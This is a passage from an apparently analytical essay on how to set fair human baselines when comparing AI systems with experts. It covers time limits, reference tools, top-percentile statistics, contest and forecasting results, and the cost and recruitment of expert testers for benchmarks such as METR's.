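| Claude Opus 4.5, 11.5 hours in the harness | 1,487 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, many hours in an improved harness | 1,363 |

Unlike o1 on PaperBench, Opus 4.5 kept improving after the first few hours, though slowly. The extra nine and a half hours in the harness saved 92 cycles, or about 6%. The improved harness saved another 124, so better elicitation helped at least as much as the extra time. An evaluator who gives people more time but keeps the system's default setup may see a human advantage that a better setup would remove.

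According to Hume, the fastest human solution was still substantially better than anything Claude had produced. He doesn't give its cycle count or the hours spent on it. It was the best result from a very large group of applicants, so it reflects both a long time budget and selection for an exceptional performer. We can't tell from it whether a typical engineer with a free week would beat 1,363 cycles.

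Hume was writing in January 2026, and Anthropic has since released more capable models, so people may have lost this lead. He had already replaced the hiring test, without making it longer. Applicants now solve puzzles using a tiny set of instructions unlike anything engineers normally write. Opus 4.5 failed the first puzzle he tried, and colleagues who knew the problem less well than he did could still outperform it. On unfamiliar problems, people may keep an advantage even within a short time limit.

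### Web access and reference tools

Extra time helps most when people can look things up. GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, tests how far the web can replace expertise. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) summarises its human baseline. Highly skilled people from outside the relevant field spent an average of more than 30 minutes per question with unrestricted web access and answered 34% correctly, compared with 25% expected from random guessing. Specialists who had or were pursuing PhDs in the field scored 65%, or 74% after allowing for questions they later identified as flawed.

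The non-experts' 34% is a stronger baseline than the same score without web access would be, because it rules out the simplest explanation, that they merely lacked the facts. Measuring how much the web helped would require a similar group without access to it.

These percentages also apply only to the full set of questions. Evaluators usually report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. Selecting questions this way raises those experts' scores and lowers those non-experts' scores, so a fair human score on Diamond requires testing new people. GPT-4 scored 39% on Diamond when GPQA came out, and later models have scored much higher.

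A dispute over reference tools followed a diagnosis study by Microsoft. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive exercises. The doctor or AI system reads a few sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests before giving a final diagnosis. Both use the same text interface, and a language model with access to the case file supplies the answers.

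The 21 physicians had a median of 12 years' experience and attempted the 56 most recent cases. They diagnosed 19.9% correctly, and the best reached 41%. Microsoft's MAI-DxO, running on OpenAI's o3, scored 79.9% in a lower-cost configuration and 85.5% in its most accurate one. Its scores cover all 304 cases, but AI systems tended to do slightly better on the 56 recent ones, so the difference in cases doesn't explain the gap. Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* announced a success rate more than four times that of experienced physicians.

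Nori and colleagues had told the physicians not to use search engines, language models or other online medical information. In *AI vs doctors*, Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) objected that the physicians lacked textbooks, imaging resources and colleagues, and that such conditions leave out much of real clinical work. New Savanna (2025) reposted a complaint by the doctor Dominic Ng, who called the comparison "rigged". Fortune (2025) reported that the Microsoft team acknowledged the restriction as a limitation.

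Nori and colleagues imposed the ban because the original cases are online, so a search could turn up the answer, and because some search engines display AI-generated summaries. They also wanted to measure what physicians could do unaided. They describe the human result as a first-order approximation and acknowledge that doctors normally consult references and colleagues. They also argue that no single doctor could master the whole range of cases, and ask whether the right comparison is with a hospital team.

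An earlier study helps estimate how much the ban mattered. In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) gave 20 clinicians 302 cases from the same journal series. The clinicians first listed possible diagnoses unaided, then revised their lists. Some could use search engines and standard medical references, while others also had AMIE, Google's diagnostic language model.

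| Condition | Correct diagnosis ranked first | Correct diagnosis in top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians unaided | 15.9% | 33.6% |
| Clinicians with search and references | 24.3% | 44.5% |
| Clinicians with AMIE as well | 25.2% | 51.8% |
| AMIE alone | 29.2% | 59.1% |

After about seven minutes with ordinary reference tools, clinicians had cut AMIE's lead by more than half on the first-ranked diagnosis and by more than 40% on the top ten. Some of this improvement may come from taking a second look at the case. An evaluator could separate this effect from that of the tools by asking another group to reconsider its answers without them.

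If references had the same proportional effect in Microsoft's study, they would have raised the physicians' accuracy from about 20% to 30%. This is only a rough estimate because the tasks differ, with McDuff and colleagues giving clinicians the whole case at once. It suggests that banning references made the headline ratio too large, but that the system would still have led without the ban.

Other conditions may have mattered as much. Nori and colleagues did not limit the length of a session, but they asked the physicians to complete as many cases as possible, which discourages spending an hour on any one case. The physicians averaged 11.8 minutes per case and completed about 36, or roughly seven hours' work.

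All 21 physicians were also generalists, who in practice might refer such patients to a specialist. MAI-DxO simulates a panel of five doctors with different roles, and the 85.5% configuration combines the conclusions of several panels. Microsoft therefore compared a simulated team with individual doctors who could not consult a colleague. As the pooled diagnoses from the Human Diagnosis Project showed, doctors can be much more accurate when their answers are combined.

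Evaluators can allow searching but prohibit sources that contain the answers. On PaperBench, Starace and colleagues let both people and AI agents use the web, except for a list of websites with existing solutions to each paper. They checked the agents' logs and gave a score of zero to the 10 of 646 runs that used a prohibited source. In a diagnosis study, evaluators could block the journal and copies of its cases but leave medical references available. They would also need to check for discussions of the cases elsewhere.

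A study can also collect unaided and assisted answers from the same people, so that readers can choose the human baseline that fits their question. In the trial reported in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026), each physician first diagnosed five cases from knowledge alone, then reassessed them with either the internet or the internet and an AI system called RaDaR. The software recorded the time spent on each case.

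### Letting experts use AI

RE-Bench, PaperBench and Anthropic's take-home test all allowed people to use AI, while METR excluded attempts on many of its other tasks if people had used prohibited AI tools. An AI-assisted score measures a person together with the assistants available at the time. For example, the best two-hour human result on Anthropic's test, which Opus 4.5 matched, came from someone who had relied heavily on that model's predecessor, Claude 4. Such baselines rise as assistants improve, even if people's own skills stay the same, and are hard to interpret unless the evaluator reports which tools people used.

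People with AI help can still score lower than the AI alone. In the study by McDuff and colleagues, clinicians with access to AMIE listed the correct diagnosis in 51.8% of cases, compared with 59.1% for AMIE alone. Hume also worried that people directing Claude during a two-hour test would always be behind, trying to work out what it had already done. An evaluator who wants the strongest available baseline should therefore test the older AI system both alone and with people using it.

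Which tools experts should get depends on what the comparison is for. An evaluator who wants to estimate what a new system adds to experts' current tools has to let them use those tools, including existing AI. Measuring what people can do without AI requires excluding it, which is becoming difficult because some experts are unwilling to work without it.

### Preparation and familiarity

An expert with days to work, a good computer and full access to the web can still lack knowledge that an insider takes for granted. In the comparison by Kwa and colleagues, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than METR's own maintainers. The contractors had relevant skills but had never worked on the code.

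The widest gap was on a task that needed hardly any skill. A maintainer added simple comments to ten files in about five minutes, while a contractor took 93 minutes and made some small mistakes. On a harder statistical change, the maintainer took 20 minutes and the contractor took 113, and the contractor's version still needed corrections before the maintainers could accept it. The difference in time understates the contractors' disadvantage. However, the range comes from only four comparisons, so it shows that familiarity can matter a great deal but does not give a reliable figure for software in general.

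Contractors often didn't know the project's tools and techniques. The AI models, which dated from 2024, had this knowledge but struggled with how the parts of the project fitted together, and none of about 30 runs completed the commenting task. More time to learn the tools in advance would probably have helped the contractors.

Preparation can also help experts make better use of a short time limit. Hume says applicants typically spend half of the two hours reading and understanding the problem. Someone who already knew the simulated chip would have almost twice as long to work on a solution. Evaluators could get much of this benefit by sending the documentation a day early, or by letting people practise on a similar problem.

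Systems often get an equivalent of practice. Nori and colleagues kept the 56 test cases hidden while they developed MAI-DxO, but could use 248 older cases from the same series. To match that, physicians would need to practise on some of the older cases, with feedback on their diagnoses.

Some evaluations use a standard between a complete outsider and a maintainer. For SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, annotators estimated how long each fix would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. TasteVal pays its experts to review the literature first.

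The evaluator then has to decide whether preparation counts towards the time budget. Suppose an engineer studies a program for a 40-hour week, after which each fix takes 5 minutes instead of 81. The engineer saves time overall only after 32 fixes. A baseline that represents the program's maintainers can leave that week out because they already know the program, but one that represents newcomers has to include it.

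## Using the best performers as the bar

An evaluator can also raise the human baseline by using a top-percentile baseline, which is set at a high percentile of human scores, such as the 80th or 95th. To set one, the evaluator tests a sample of people and takes the score at the chosen percentile. Using a contest leaderboard takes less work, because the organisers have already tested and ranked the contestants. Either way, the baseline depends on a few people near the top, which makes it much harder to estimate than an average.

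### How many people it takes

The best scorer among n people drawn at random from a pool outscores n/(n + 1) of the pool on average. If one more person from the pool took the same test, each of the n + 1 people would be equally likely to score highest, ignoring ties, so the newcomer would beat all the others with probability 1/(n + 1). The best of three people is therefore at the 75th percentile on average. PaperBench's human scores came from the best of three attempts at each paper, so they represent a good member of its PhD-level pool, not an outstanding one.

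The best of three can also score far from the 75th percentile. If a share q of the pool scores below some level, the chance that all n people score below it is q^n. With three people, there is a 5% chance that the best is below the 37th percentile and a 5% chance that the best is above the 98th.

By the same formula, an evaluator needs at least 59 people to be 95% sure that the best of them exceeds the 95th percentile. The probability that none of them does is 0.95^n, which must fall below 0.05. It is about 0.051 for 58 people and 0.0485 for 59.

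| Percentile the best person should exceed | People needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 75th | 11 |
| 80th | 14 |
| 90th | 29 |
| 95th | 59 |
| 99th | 299 |

Few expert baselines are this large. Even if Microsoft had drawn its 21 physicians at random, it could not have been 95% sure that the best of them was above the 90th percentile of similar doctors.

Testing 59 people doesn't give a precise estimate of the 95th percentile. The best score falls on average at 59/60, or about the 98th percentile, so using it would set the bar too high. The third-best score is a better estimate because it falls on average at 57/60, or the 95th percentile, but in any one sample it could easily fall anywhere from the 90th to the 99th.

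### Skill and luck in a top score

The top scorer in a single sitting is usually both good and lucky. Some of their guesses were right, or the questions happened to suit them, and they are unlikely to be as lucky on a retest.

In an invented example, twenty experts average 50 points. Skill has a standard deviation of 8 points and luck on the day has a standard deviation of 6, so single scores have a standard deviation of √(8² + 6²) = 10. The best of twenty normally distributed scores is on average about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, or about 69 here. Skill accounts for 64 of the 100 points of variance, so on a retest the winner would keep an average of 64% of their lead over the mean and score about 62. A system that reliably scores 65 would fall short of the original 69 even though it is better than the person who achieved it.

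Repeated attempts separate skill from luck. If everyone takes the test twice, the correlation between the two sets of scores estimates the share of variance that comes from skill, which is 0.64 in this example. Averaging four sittings halves the spread due to luck, to 3 points. The top average is then about 66, and the person who earned it can expect to score about 64 next time, a drop of two points instead of seven. If people can't repeat the test, the evaluator can pick the top scorer on half of the questions and report that person's score on the other half. Taking the best attempt on each task separately, as TasteVal does, makes the result depend more on luck, because a different person can get lucky on each task.

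Luck could explain the whole ranking in Epoch AI's FrontierMath competition. The best team solved six problems and the worst solved three, and all the solved problems came from the same set of eight. If every team had a 50% chance of solving each of those eight, which is roughly the actual average, the best and worst teams would typically finish about four problems apart. The actual gap was only three, so the winning team's score of 26% may not mean it was stronger than the others.

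AI systems at the top of a leaderboard also owe some of their lead to luck. The benchmark ForecastBench compares AI systems' forecasts with those of superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard. By April, after more questions had resolved, three of them had fallen below it, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026).

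### The pool behind a percentile

How much a percentile shows depends on who is in the pool. At the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students, an OpenAI system outscored all but five of 330 contestants, which put it in the 98th percentile, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). The same year, another OpenAI model came second among about a dozen finalists at the World Tour Finals of AtCoder, a Japanese programming-contest site. That is only around the 90th percentile, but the finalists were some of the best competitive programmers in the world.

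Even the "top 1%" varies from contest to contest. *MathArena* (2025) tests AI models on new mathematics contests soon after they take place, so that the models are unlikely to have seen the problems in training. It compares the models with the top 1% of contestants in three American competitions.

| | AIME | HMMT | SMT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% of contestants | 84.4% | 66.8% | 77.0% |
| o4-mini (high) | 91.7% | 82.5% | 88.7% |
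| o3 (high) | 89.2% | 77.5% | 87.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.5% | 82.5% | 84.9% |

The models' scores are averages over four attempts, so they don't benefit from picking the best of several attempts. But AIME has only 30 problems, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead there is less than one problem. All three contests also require only a final answer. On the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which requires written proofs, even the top models of the time scored below 25%.

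MLE-bench, which OpenAI built from past competitions on the data-science site Kaggle, uses medals as its bar. A system earns the medal that its score would have won on the original leaderboard. Kaggle's medal cut-offs depend on how many teams entered, so the same medal can represent different percentiles in different competitions.

Open contests draw many entrants, but they mix serious competitors with casual ones. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, reports that its ALE-Agent placed first against 804 people in one of AtCoder's regular heuristic contests, using $1,300 of computing. That result is above the 99th percentile of entrants, but a dozen finalists chosen from the strongest competitors may be harder to beat.

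### Programming contests

The ICPC World Finals is the world championship for university programming teams. In 2025 OpenAI's entry solved all twelve problems, enough for first place, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached gold-medal level. In OpenAI's entry, GPT-5 solved eleven problems and an experimental model solved the hardest one after nine submissions, which The Decoder says no human team managed. A perfect score shows that a system passed the bar, but it doesn't measure by how much.

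AtCoder's heuristic final avoids this ceiling by setting an open-ended optimisation problem on which contestants can keep improving their scores. In 2025 the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak beat OpenAI's model by about 9.5%, 1.81 trillion points to 1.65 trillion, in a ten-hour contest, according to GovTech's *Can Humans Prevail Against AI in Coding Competitions*. The model had led for most of the day. Dębiak had apparently hardly slept during three days of competitions, according to heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025), so his score may understate what he can do when rested.

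The 2026 final lasted two days. Under the rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026), submissions closed overnight and the final ranking used new test inputs, which limits the benefit of tuning a program to the visible ones. The organisers also chose a problem they expected to suit people. OpenAI's system still won easily. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports Dębiak's guess that people would need at least a few more days to match its score.

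OpenAI's system then won the algorithm final, where problems have exact solutions and the time limit is seven hours. It solved all five problems for 8,300 points, while the best of the 12 human finalists scored 4,300. No human finalist solved problems C or E, so by the point values in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026), the top human must have solved A (900), B (900) and D (2,500). A combined score counting every problem solved by any of the 12 would therefore also have been 4,300. The system had the same amount of time as the humans and no internet access, but it had software for applying extra computing power during the contest, so the resources were not equal. OpenAI also sponsored the event.

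Unlike an ordinary baseline, a contest gives evaluators new problems, objective scoring, and competitors who have prepared for years and have money and reputation at stake. AtCoder, for example, offered a first prize of one million yen in each division, plus 600,000 yen for a winner who also beat the AI.

The tasks, however, are short and artificial. Organisers state the problem precisely, supply everything needed and give quick feedback on submissions. Much professional work involves deciding what the problem is, coping with an unfamiliar project or waiting weeks for a result. AtCoder's finals also reward speed, which favours AI systems, and they are individual competitions, so they don't measure what colleagues could do together. The 2026 results are strong evidence that OpenAI's system beats elite programmers at contest problems within a day or two, but weak evidence about projects that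 take a team months.

### Professional forecasters

Forecasting has top performers with long records of predicting real events. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench uses the median of superforecasters' predictions as its human bar, so the bar is a team's pooled score rather than the best individual's. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the scores of systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from that bar.

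A test of whether superforecasters were more accurate gave a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi AI's system and between 0.14 and 0.16 for the others. These values are too high to rule out equal accuracy, but they don't establish it, because they are also compatible with a modest human lead. Cassi AI's system did rank above the superforecasters on "market questions", which come from prediction platforms and often need judgement about one-off events.

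The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, and the institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with systems answering later questions. It acknowledges that this adjustment grows less reliable with time and plans a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and did little updating, although discussion and updating are essential to their method. Good Judgment has an interest in the outcome because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but both points are reasonable criticisms of the conditions behind the baseline.

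On market questions, systems also see the current market price and may do well by copying it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, compared ForecastBench's 527 entrants with the prices they received. Of those with enough resolved questions, 442 did worse than the price, and none beat it after a correction for the number of tests. Without that correction, about 26 of 527 entrants exactly as good as the price would seem to differ from it by luck at the usual 5% threshold. Cassi AI's system and the superforecaster median came closest to beating the price. Parity between the two on these questions may therefore mean that both are about as accurate as the market.

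In early 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus ran a tournament with a fresher baseline. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the bots' questions at the same time as the bots, which could not see the professionals' answers. Metaculus chose the bot team using separate questions, so no bot was selected for lucky results on the 99. It then combined the forecasts on each side, mostly by taking medians.

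The professionals won narrowly. The bot team's average head-to-head score was −1.25, where zero means equal performance, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. The bots' score had been −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. The professionals were more accurate on 64% of the questions in 2026, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

People do better in the individual rankings, where nine of the ten professionals finished above every bot. However, many of their confidence intervals overlap, and Metaculus considers the team comparison more rigorous because ranking more individuals makes it more likely that someone is misplaced by luck. It also ranks bots by total score instead of average score, so that a bot can't win by being lucky on a few questions. Both sides answered the same questions under current conditions, so these results are better evidence than ForecastBench's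 2024 baseline. They indicate that the best bots are close to a team of professionals on questions that resolve within months.

### Research mathematics in First Proof

First Proof tests AI systems on problems that mathematicians have solved but not yet published. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the June 2026 round, in which the organisers collected ten problems with proofs of at most eight pages and ran four systems themselves, with a 24-hour limit and no human help. In the first round, in February, entrants ran their own systems, and OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* disclosed that people had chosen some of the company's answers as the best of a few attempts.

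Thirty specialists reviewed the anonymous June answers much as they would journal submissions, with two or three reviewers per answer. They rated each answer as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions or deserving rejection. The top two ratings counted as passes. An error was minor if the referee was confident that a knowledgeable mathematician could fix it without another review.

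ProofCouncil, an academic team's harness that mainly used GPT-5.5 Pro, gave passing answers to six problems and lost a seventh to a technical fault. GPT-5.5 Pro on its own and a harness from the University of California, Los Angeles, each passed five. Princeton's Momus passed one. Together the four systems solved seven. One ProofCouncil proof took a new approach that impressed the referees, but other answers cited papers that didn't contain the claimed results. No system made substantial progress on the metric geometry problem, which the organisers singled out as a complete failure.

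No mathematician took the test, although Nature reported that the systems had fallen short of top mathematicians and Scientific American ran the headline *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. The human score is ten out of ten by design, because each problem came from someone who had already solved it. That score combines the work of specialists in their own fields, often over weeks, and probably no single mathematician could match it in 24 hours. The organisers also tried the problems on several weaker models beforehand and dropped any that those models solved, which makes the set harder for AI.

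The contributors' accounts of their own work give a rough idea of the time behind that human score.

| Problem | Human effort | Systems that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Combinatorial topology | 3–4 hours | 4 of 4 |
| Computability theory | Several days | 3 of 4 |
| Metric geometry | Two weeks at a third of working time | 0 of 4 |
| Von Neumann algebras | 2–3 weeks (estimate for a strong graduate student) | 0 of 4 |
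| Stochastic differential equations | 4–5 weeks | 1 of 4 |
| Lattice theory | 4–5 months for two people | 2 of 3 |

The time people spent on a problem was a poor predictor of whether the systems solved it. Two systems produced essentially flawless proofs of the lattice result, which took its contributors months, while all four failed on a geometry problem that took less than a week of full-time work. Some of the human time went into finding the right question or bringing together the right people, whereas the systems were given a finished problem.

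Results improved in the October 2026 round, which allowed proofs of up to 12 pages. First Proof (2026) reported that ProofCouncil, now using GPT-6 Astra as its main model, solved nine of ten problems, while GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven. ProofCouncil cost $1,888 and GPT-6 Astra alone cost $36. Of the other three systems, MerLean solved four problems, Anthropic's Siege solved three, and Humanize, the only one with an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), solved none. Together, the systems solved all ten problems, matching the human score.

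First Proof also changed the scoring. Referees marked correctness from −1 to 1, an average of at least 0.5 counted as a pass, and a blank answer scored zero. This rewards a system for recognising when it has no proof. Siege submitted nothing for five problems, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). Because the problems and the scoring both changed, *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against combining the June and October results into one success rate. ProofCouncil's rise from six to nine therefore reflects both better models and a different test. Its proofs also fell short of a good journal article in their citations, which the referees judged adequate in only seven of the ten.

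Unsolved problems set an even higher bar, because no mathematician has solved them. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich, quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, said that one of them, on the Riemann hypothesis, would earn a person an instant Fields Medal. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to *New Math from OpenAI* by the blogger thezvi (2026). That implies a success rate below one in five, even if every manuscript is correct and solves a different problem. Nobody knows how many of these problems mathematicians would have solved with comparable effort, because many open problems have had little expert attention.

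## Recruiting, paying and motivating experts, and what it costs

Contest entrants already want to win, but an evaluator who writes new tasks has to find qualified people, pay them, and give them a reason to keep going when an attempt goes badly. Recruitment, pay and motivation affect who takes part and when they give up, and so affect the baseline.

### How METR collects human times

Most of the human completion times behind METR's time horizons come from HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. Kwa and colleagues used 97 of these tasks, ranging in length from one minute to 30 hours. The easiest involve looking up a fact on Wikipedia, while harder ones include fixing a subtle bug in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library.

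The contractors worked in the same software environment as the AI agents. METR recorded the contractors' screens and audio to check for cheating. Each task had a target score, and contractors earned bonuses for reaching it and for finishing faster than other baseliners. Kwa and colleagues kept 286 of about 460 HCAST attempts, leaving out failures, attempts on tasks they had not selected, and attempts with problems such as the use of forbidden AI tools.

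The study included more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. METR's own staff made 249 of them, on questions that take only seconds, so nearly all the time went into the other 558, on HCAST and RE-Bench. Those attempts averaged about four and a half hours each, or nearly nine hours for each of the 286 successes. The second figure is somewhat inflated because it includes the eight-hour RE-Bench attempts, which had no target score.

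Kwa and colleagues watched 50 of the recordings and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, contractors spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. They also spent more than a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to do a routine piece of network configuration. The measured time on a short task may therefore depend as much on the instructions as on the problem.

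### Why people give up, and how to count their failures

METR's contractors could abandon a task and start another, and the bonuses sometimes made this the sensible choice. In a hypothetical example, each success earns a $200 bonus. After two hours on a hard task, a contractor thinks she has a 20% chance of finishing it with four more hours, so those hours are worth $10 each in expected bonus. A new task with a 60% chance of success in two hours is worth $60 an hour. She should switch, even if she would eventually have solved the first task.

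Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme, which they designed to collect as many successful attempts as possible, had this effect. They then excluded the failed attempts, partly because many seemed to have failed for reasons that had little to do with how difficult the task would be for an AI system. Some contractors lacked the right expertise, and others may have been bored or interrupted. But excluding failures makes tasks look shorter than they are, especially long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeed.

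In another invented example, seven engineers attempt a task with an eight-hour limit. Four finish, after 2, 3, 4 and 6 hours, and three are still working when time runs out. METR's method takes the geometric mean of the four successes, about 3.5 hours. If the evaluator instead counts each failure as "longer than eight hours", the median of all seven times is 6 hours, no matter how much longer the other three would have taken.

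This correction works much worse if people quit early. Suppose the three unsuccessful engineers leave after one hour, so the evaluator knows only that each needed more than an hour. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when patients leave a study before it ends, normally assumes that people who left would have fared like those who stayed. The estimate then drops back to between 3 and 4 hours. But engineers tend to leave when the work is going badly, so the three would probably have been slower than the rest. An evaluator can preserve more information by paying people for the full session whether or not they succeed, and by asking everyone who stops early why.

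*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* gives a more extreme case. One task takes people anywhere from 1 to 10 hours and another takes 1 to 100, with every duration in each range equally likely. With an eight-hour cut-off, the successful times on both tasks average about 4.5 hours, although the true averages are 5.5 and 50.5. But the success rates are 78% and 7%, so evaluators should publish them alongside the times.

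In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that accounting for failed human attempts raised AI systems' time horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The treatment of failures therefore matters more for claims that a system can do eight-hour tasks than for claims about the pace of progress. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had assigned stronger people to harder tasks. If it had, that could also change the doubling time.

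In the AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, a METR researcher and co-author of the study, said that it would be good to include failures, but that doing this well would take more attempts per task. The host, Daniel Filan, raised another problem with timing only those who succeed. He said that people who can solve a simple differential equation may take about as long to do it as other people take to multiply two two-digit numbers by hand, although far fewer people can solve the equation. Rein replied that METR wants to separate a task's length from the expertise it requires. A time horizon therefore doesn't show how rare the successful people are, even though their rarity makes them harder for an evaluator to recruit.

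### A cost formula

The labour cost of a baseline is:

cost = tasks × attempts per task × people per attempt × hours × hourly wage

METR (2026) paid experienced open-source developers $150 an hour in one productivity experiment and $50 an hour in the next. The table applies both rates to a baseline of ten tasks with three attempts at each, and counts a week as 40 hours.

| Who attempts each task | Paid hours in total | Cost at $50 an hour | Cost at $150 an hour |
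|---|---|---|---|
| One expert for a day | 240 | $12,000 | $36,000 |
| One expert for a week | 1,200 | $60,000 | $180,000 |
| A team of four for a week | 4,800 | $240,000 | $720,000 |

Each of the three designs produces only 30 results. For the price of 30 team results, the evaluator could buy 120 week-long attempts by individuals, which would give a much more precise average. The team design is worth the money only if the evaluator needs to know what people can do as a team.

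The number of attempts needed also depends on the success rate. If an evaluator wants completion times from three successful attempts per task and half of attempts fail, each task needs six attempts on average, and the team baseline costs $1.44 million at the higher wage. If only one in four attempts succeeds, it costs $2.88 million. Failures are most common on long, hard tasks, where each failure also costs the most.

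One of METR's authors said in a reply to the HCAST contributor's post that METR had spent more than $150,000 on baselines, not counting infrastructure or the bounties it paid for new tasks. Over 2,529 hours, that is at least about $60 an hour. Rein said that creating the tasks was still the most expensive part of the work, but that paying people could cost more once tasks took weeks or months.

The formula also leaves out preparation. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a test of how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments, recruited 24 experts and paid each for 4 to 16 hours of background reading. That comes to 96 to 384 hours in total, which would cost up to $57,600 at $150 an hour.

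### Tasks that nobody has timed

Cost and difficulty have left METR with few measured human times for long tasks, where they now matter most. When METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but the number of these with a measured human time fell from six to five. METR estimated the times for the other 26.

The larger suite narrowed the uncertainty around recent models' horizons. For Claude Opus 4.5, the top of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But METR calculates that interval as if each human time were exact, whether measured or estimated. ErnestScribbler found that including uncertainty in the human times widened intervals by 14%.

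METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, described even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. In May, METR warned about horizons above 16 hours, and in November it introduced its longer tasks.

The formula gives a rough cost for filling the January gap. Three successful eight-hour attempts at each of the 26 tasks would take 624 hours and cost $93,600 at $150 an hour. If only half of the attempts succeeded, the cost would be about $187,000. Many of the tasks take longer than eight hours, so the actual cost would be higher. An organisation that had already spent $150,000 on baselines might be able to raise that much, which suggests that money was not the only obstacle.

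### Finding people who qualify

Longer tasks usually require more specialised people. Rein said that METR had fewer baselines on longer tasks because such people are harder to find, cost more and fail more often. A narrow speciality may not have 59 available people, the number needed to set a bar at the 95th percentile.

The best candidates often have well-paid jobs. Jaffe and Sherburn's experts had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, NVIDIA and the University of Oxford. A company may forbid outside work or object to its staff helping to test a competitor's product, so former employees can be easier to hire. Evaluators who can't match these experts' salaries have to rely on curiosity, prestige or goodwill. At Epoch's FrontierMath competition, for example, participants outside the top three teams received $150 for 4.5 hours, about $33 an hour.

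Recruitment through personal and professional networks makes the sample less representative. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, accuses METR of relying on "an exceedingly small, biased sample of their peers". Most of METR's contractors did attend one of the world's top 100 universities. This could make the human times shorter than those of typical professionals, which would also shorten the AI systems' horizons. However, METR has noted that its contractors would be slower than leading engineers, such as those at AI companies, and that they probably took longer than professionals already familiar with the work. Witkin's criticism is a good reason to report whom the times represent, but it doesn't show that METR's horizons are too long.

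Even fewer experts are available for dangerous subjects. Before showing people detailed questions about pathogens or cyberattacks, an evaluator has to check their backgrounds and have them agree to keep the material secret. The checks take time, and some qualified people will refuse or fail them. Secrecy also limits how much experts can prepare. Even for ordinary machine-learning tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn gave experts only a high-level summary of the problem while they did their background reading. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to publish experts' specific fields and experience, but in a small speciality those details could reveal who took part.

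Fatigue and competing commitments become problems when an attempt lasts several days. PaperBench's participants worked part-time over four weeks, so they could keep their other commitments but had to remind themselves where they had left off after each break. A person who works intensively for five days avoids those breaks but may be tired by the end. Evaluators should therefore record when people worked as well as for how long.

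### Developers who don't want to work without AI

METR has also found it harder to recruit people for work without AI. In an early 2025 experiment, experienced developers worked on their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI tools. The developers took 19% longer with AI. METR began a second experiment that August with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Together they had a median of ten years' experience and supplied more than 800 tasks.

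More developers than before refused to take part in METR's study because they would have had to do half of their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said he avoided issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. Some developers were also less likely to finish the tasks that METR had assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them.

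The raw results suggested that AI now saved time. Returning developers took 18% less time with it and new recruits 4% less, though both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers these results unreliable and believes the true saving was likely larger, because the missing people and tasks are probably those that AI helps most. The cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also discouraged people from taking part, but METR thinks the main cause was developers' higher expectations of AI.

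The same reluctance can distort a human baseline that excludes AI. The people who still volunteer may have unusual habits or skills, and nobody knows whether they are faster or slower unaided than those who refuse. If the evaluator assigns the tasks, people can't hold back the slow ones, but they can still give up on them. A baseline that lasts several days needs those slow tasks. METR suggests shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, which could help with a test that lasts an afternoon but not with one meant to measure what people can do in a week.

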